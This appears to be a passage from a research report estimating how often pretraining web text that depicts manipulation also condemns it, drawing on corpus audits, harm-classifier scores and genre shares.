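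| Guilt | "Mention what you've paid for before you ask." | "Notice if he mentions what he's paid for before he asks." |
| False identity | "Say you're calling from the bank's fraud team." | "Hang up if a caller says they're from the bank's fraud team." |

None of these sentences states that the tactic is wrong. Under a strict scheme, all six would count as uncondemned, even though half of them are meant to help stop it. Labelling all six as "instructing" would be no better, so that label should apply only to pages that teach the reader to manipulate. Pages that teach the reader to resist manipulation need a separate label, and another to record whether they also criticise the manipulator.

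Many how-to pages oppose manipulation without explicitly condemning it. A bank's security page can list ten ways to spot a fake email without mentioning the people who send them, and a headline like "Don't be fooled" may even suggest that the reader is to blame for being deceived. Pages for people in controlling relationships are more likely to say outright that the partner's behaviour is wrong, partly because readers may doubt it.

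Some sales guides condemn one form of manipulation while teaching another. An author might write, "Never invent a discount. It's dishonest. Just keep the customer talking until they're too tired to say no." A single label for the page would capture only one of these judgements. Similarly, a web designer may condemn hidden fees as deceptive and then recommend making the "decline" button hard to see.

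The studies of news and forums above don't give a condemnation rate for how-to pages. A useful first step would be to count how many pages about manipulation are written for the manipulator and how many for the target. Suppose that 80% of pages for targets condemn the tactic, at least by implication, and 2% of pages for manipulators do. The overall rate would be about 25% if 30% of the pages were for targets, and about 57% if 70% were. The share of pages written for targets would therefore affect the estimate more than small errors in labelling tone.

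Since sales guides tend to avoid words like "scam", researchers could start with a tactic, such as a false deadline, and search for descriptions of it in both approving and disapproving language. They would also need to decide how to count copies. If a hundred local banks publish the same fraud warning, counting every copy could make how-to pages look much more disapproving than counting it once.

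## What audits of web-scale training data show

Audits of pretraining data have measured how much harmful text a corpus contains or which genres its pages belong to, but none seems to have measured how often depictions of manipulation also condemn it. One audit separates pages that discuss a harm from pages that promote it, which is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring stance at this scale.

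### Discussing a harm and promoting it

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, labelled three million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl (a huge public archive of the web) and two filtered versions of it, C4 and FineWeb. The labels cover five kinds of harm: hate and violence, "ideological harm" (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page is safe if it is unrelated to the harm, topical if it discusses the harm, and toxic if it promotes the harm or carries it out. For example, an IBM page about ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

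The table below shows topical pages as a share of topical and toxic pages combined. The published percentages are rounded, so the figures for individual harms could be off by around five percentage points.

| Harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate and violence | 86% | 90% | 92% |
| Ideological harm | 78% | 76% | 78% |
| Sexual content | 19% | 50% | 61% |
| Illegal activities | 43% | 63% | 73% |
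| Self-inflicted harm | 31% | 64% | 45% |
| All harms | 45% | 76% | 73% |

Common Crawl's overall topical share is low largely because of pornography. Pages with toxic sexual content make up 2.2% of Common Crawl, more than half of the 4.1% that are toxic in any way. Leaving out sexual content raises Common Crawl's topical share from 45% to about 58% but barely changes the share in the other two collections.

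### How accurate are the labels?

GPT-4o assigned the labels using a long prompt with definitions and examples. To test the prompt, Mendu and colleagues took a million random pages from Common Crawl and had GPT-4o pick out any that were even remotely connected to one of the harms. From the roughly 50,000 pages that remained, they chose a varied set of 491, including some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts labelled these separately and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was fairly high (alpha 0.77).

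Measured against the experts' labels, the prompt's "toxic" labels had 87% precision and 79% recall. Both figures were 77% for illegal activities, the category that includes fraud. The test set has only 21 toxic pages in that category, so its recall has a margin of error of at least 18 points. The real recall may also be lower, because harmful pages that the initial search missed had little chance of entering the test set.

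The prompt did worse on hate and violence, with 73% precision and 61% recall. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to "reporting" pages, which relay what somebody said or did without justifying it. Pages of this kind also caused most of the false alarms in a smaller classifier they trained on GPT-4o's labels. These errors look like another case of mistaking mention for use.

The published accuracy figures cover only the toxic label, so they aren't enough to correct the shares in the table. The labels also depend heavily on the model. Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages and Gemma 2 27B found 23% with the same prompt, although the team had tuned that prompt for GPT-4o.

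### Why the topical share isn't a condemnation rate

The topical label covers criticism of violent ideologies, but also neutral histories of riots and tutorials on ethical hacking, so a topical page does not necessarily condemn the harm it discusses. If a third of FineWeb's topical pages about illegal activities condemned them and none of the toxic pages did, the condemnation rate for that category would be 24%, compared with a topical share of 73%.

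The scheme also has no category for manipulation. It counts guides to financial fraud as illegal activities and health disinformation as ideological harm, but a partner's guilt trips and a shop's fake countdown clock don't clearly fit any category. Even the figures for illegal activities give little information about fraud, because smuggling makes up 47% of the toxic content in that category and hacking 33%, which leaves about a fifth for everything else.

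Some manipulation is labelled as toxic. The team took snippets from the same web pages to test how language models continue them. One snippet, which GPT-4o labelled toxic, advises the reader to text a man a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test and copy in his girlfriend. But without a separate label for manipulation, nobody can count such pages.

Toxic pages can also condemn manipulation. Pages that spread false claims about vaccines are toxic because they misinform, but they often accuse officials and drug companies of lying to the public. Such an accusation condemns deception even if the deception never happened. The topical share is therefore not even an upper limit on the condemnation rate.

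Overlapping labels cause a smaller problem. A page can be toxic for more than one harm, so the five toxic percentages for Common Crawl add up to 4.3%, slightly more than the total of 4.1%. A page about a violent smuggler could also be topical for one harm and toxic for another.

### What filtering changes

C4 and FineWeb have similar topical shares, but for different reasons.

| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Topical pages per toxic page |
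|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8 |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 3.2 |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 2.7 |

C4 has about half as many toxic pages as Common Crawl and twice as many topical ones. FineWeb has nearly as many toxic pages as Common Crawl but three times as many topical ones. Mendu and colleagues attribute the extra topical pages to the mix of sites, since the filtered collections contain less shopping and more news, health and law. The comparison only suggests what the filters do, because it doesn't follow the same pages before and after filtering.

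Some filters remove pages that contain words from a list of sexual and hateful terms. A guide to high-pressure selling is unlikely to contain any of these words, but a forum post may well repeat a controlling partner's insults to condemn them. Such a filter could therefore lower the condemnation rate for manipulation while raising the topical share for the five harms.

### Harm scores don't record stance

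Other audits score each page for harm. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) developed a scale from 0, for pages suitable for everyone, to 5, for content such as hate speech and instructions for illegal acts. They used a language model to score sample pages, then trained smaller classifiers on the results. Minder and colleagues used one of these, the SafeLM classifier, to select the harmful documents to which they added moral reflections.

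The scale measures how unsuitable a page is for a general audience, regardless of the page's attitude toward what it describes. A brief mention of a crime is enough for a 3, and detailed references to illegal activities are enough for a 4. A newspaper's full account of a fraud trial could therefore score 4 even if it condemns the fraud throughout. A guide to making relatives feel guilty might score 0 or 1, since guilt-tripping isn't a crime and the guide may contain no bad language.

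Minder and colleagues ran the classifier on Dolma 3, a large open pretraining corpus, and treated documents scoring 3 or more as harmful. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore samples of the flagged documents.

| SafeLM score | Share of documents | Given a lower score by Claude |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 77.4% | Not checked |
| 1 | 9.7% | Not checked |
| 2 | 8.2% | Not checked |
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% |
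| 5 | 1.0% | 97% |

The classifier flagged 4.7% of documents, but most of these look like false alarms. Of the 975 sampled documents that the classifier scored 5, Claude gave 2.7% the same score and rated 61% as benign (0 or 1). Typical false alarms included source code, chemical safety sheets, spam and domain registration records. If the samples are representative, 10% to 38% of the flagged documents would keep a score of 3 or more, or about 0.5% to 1.8% of the corpus. The range is wide because most of the documents that scored 4 could have dropped to 3 or as low as 0.

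The high number of false alarms comes partly from how Maini and colleagues trained their classifiers. To catch as much unsafe text as possible, they gave unsafe examples 100 times the weight of safe ones when training the larger classifiers. In their own test, the version they released still found only 66% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or higher. The check on Dolma 3 covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

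False alarms did little harm in the reflections experiment, where they only added moral comment to some harmless pages. They would be a serious problem for anyone using the flagged documents to study condemnation, because labellers would spend much of their time on source code and spam. The flagged documents would also leave out most manipulation that breaks no law.

### Adding condemnation by rewriting pages

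Developers can also change the condemnation rate by rewriting text. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn harmful web pages into about 100 billion tokens of school lessons, podcast scripts and family conversations, with instructions to explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive. They also turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, such as one involving fraud or deception, and explains why. They then rewrote those dialogues as articles with a moral lesson.

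The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of this material. They then gave the models instruction training and some further training on maths problems, which tends to weaken a model's refusals, and measured how often each one complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
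| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing unsafe pages made the model somewhat worse, and adding rewritten versions that explain the harm made it better. This is some evidence that condemnation in pretraining text helps. But the rewriting also removed dangerous details, and the refusal dialogues closely resemble behaviour that scores well on the test, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of condemnation.

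A condemnation rate measured on raw web pages would probably be too low for a corpus that also includes synthetic text, so researchers should sample from the final training mixture.

### Which genres make up a web corpus?

To combine the rates for different genres, researchers need to know how much of each genre a corpus contains. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats. They also measured how the mix changes when a quality filter, either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, about 15% of the total. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, and DCLM favours text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

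| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment sections and Q&A forums | 9.1% | 5.6% | 15.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Essays, editorials and other non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

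News, forums, tutorials and creative writing together supply about 24% of the tokens before filtering. Personal blogs alone supply almost as much, and there seems to be no study of how bloggers judge manipulation. Their attitudes could vary widely, since some write about leaving a controlling partner and others about closing a sale.

The categories don't always match the genres that would be useful for studying condemnation. Editorials count as non-fiction rather than news, so the news share leaves out the part of a newspaper most likely to contain judgements. Film scripts may count as audio transcripts, along with podcasts and court hearings. The labels are reasonably accurate for clear cases. The classifier agreed with a much larger model 92% of the time on the 79% of pages where the larger model was confident. Pages that mix genres are harder to label.

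Wettig and colleagues also sorted the pages by topic. "Social life", which includes family and relationships, makes up 4.8% of the tokens before the FineWeb-Edu filter and 1.3% after it. An educational filter could therefore remove much of the discussion of manipulative partners and relatives, and leave a larger proportion of text about fraud or propaganda. Topic and format are nearly independent, so researchers who want a varied sample should use both, for example by sampling comment sections about relationships separately from comment sections about business.

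*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of labels. It used a small language model to label more than three billion documents from existing corpora. The labels include 18 content types, such as news reports, opinion pieces, instructions, conversations and creative writing. A document can have several types, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Researchers would have to decide how to divide these documents between types before using the shares as weights.

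Two other properties in the same data could help with a condemnation study. One rates commercial bias on a scale that ends in "pure marketing", which could help find sales pages that manipulate their readers, since the condemnation rate should exclude them. The other rates safety, and its instructions distinguish discussing a harmful subject from promoting it. Neither records whether a page condemns manipulation. Idahl and colleagues checked their model against Gemini 3 Pro rather than human labellers, so the two models may share some mistakes. They also found that one collection's mix of content types varies between languages, even though its makers processed every language the same way, so genre shares for English may not hold for German or Finnish.

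The web collection HPLT 3.0 has register labels, which describe the kind of language a text uses, such as narrative, informational or instructional. These could help separate stories from reports in many languages, but they wouldn't distinguish guides for scammers from guides to avoiding scams, since both are instructional.

### How much does the mix matter?

The genre shares make it possible to work out how far the overall condemnation rate could move when only the mix of text changes. The other figures in this example are assumptions, and it covers only five genres.

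| Genre | Text that depicts manipulation | Share of that text that condemns it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personal blogs | 2% | 50% |
| News | 5% | 70% |
| Forums | 5% | 50% |
| How-to pages | 2% | 10% |
| Fiction | 30% | 30% |

The overall rate is a weighted average of the genre rates. Each genre's weight is its share of the corpus multiplied by the first percentage.

Wettig and colleagues report shares of tokens. If a page of fiction is five times as long as any other page, converting these to shares of pages requires dividing fiction's weight by five.

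The results below include two more corpora. One is a mix that Wettig and colleagues designed to improve scores on two question-answering tests. In it, tutorials rise to 20.3% of the tokens and creative writing falls to 0.3%. The other adds complete novels to the unfiltered web text, as some developers have done with collections of books. The assumptions are that novels make up 5% of the tokens, that each is 100 times as long as an ordinary web page, that all of them depict some manipulation, and that 30% condemn it.

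| Corpus | Rate by tokens | Rate by pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered web text | 47% | 52% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 46% | 50% |
| DCLM filter | 40% | 46% |
| Mix designed for two tests | 40% | 41% |
| Unfiltered web text plus novels | 35% | 52% |

Fiction has a disproportionate effect on the estimate because so much of it depicts manipulation. It makes up 1.9% of the unfiltered tokens but 28% of the tokens in texts that depict manipulation, a share that rises to 51% after the DCLM filter. Adding the novels lowers the condemnation rate from 47% to 35% when measured by tokens but hardly changes it when measured by pages, because there are so few novels. For a corpus with many books, the choice between tokens and pages could therefore affect the estimate more than the choice of filter.

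The assumed condemnation rates affect the estimate at least as much as the genre mix does. The rate for unfiltered web text is 41% by tokens if 20% of the blog text that depicts manipulation condemns it, and 54% if 80% does. A stricter definition of condemnation could easily halve the rate in every genre, which would lower the overall figure from 47% to 24%, a larger effect than that of any change to the mix in this example.
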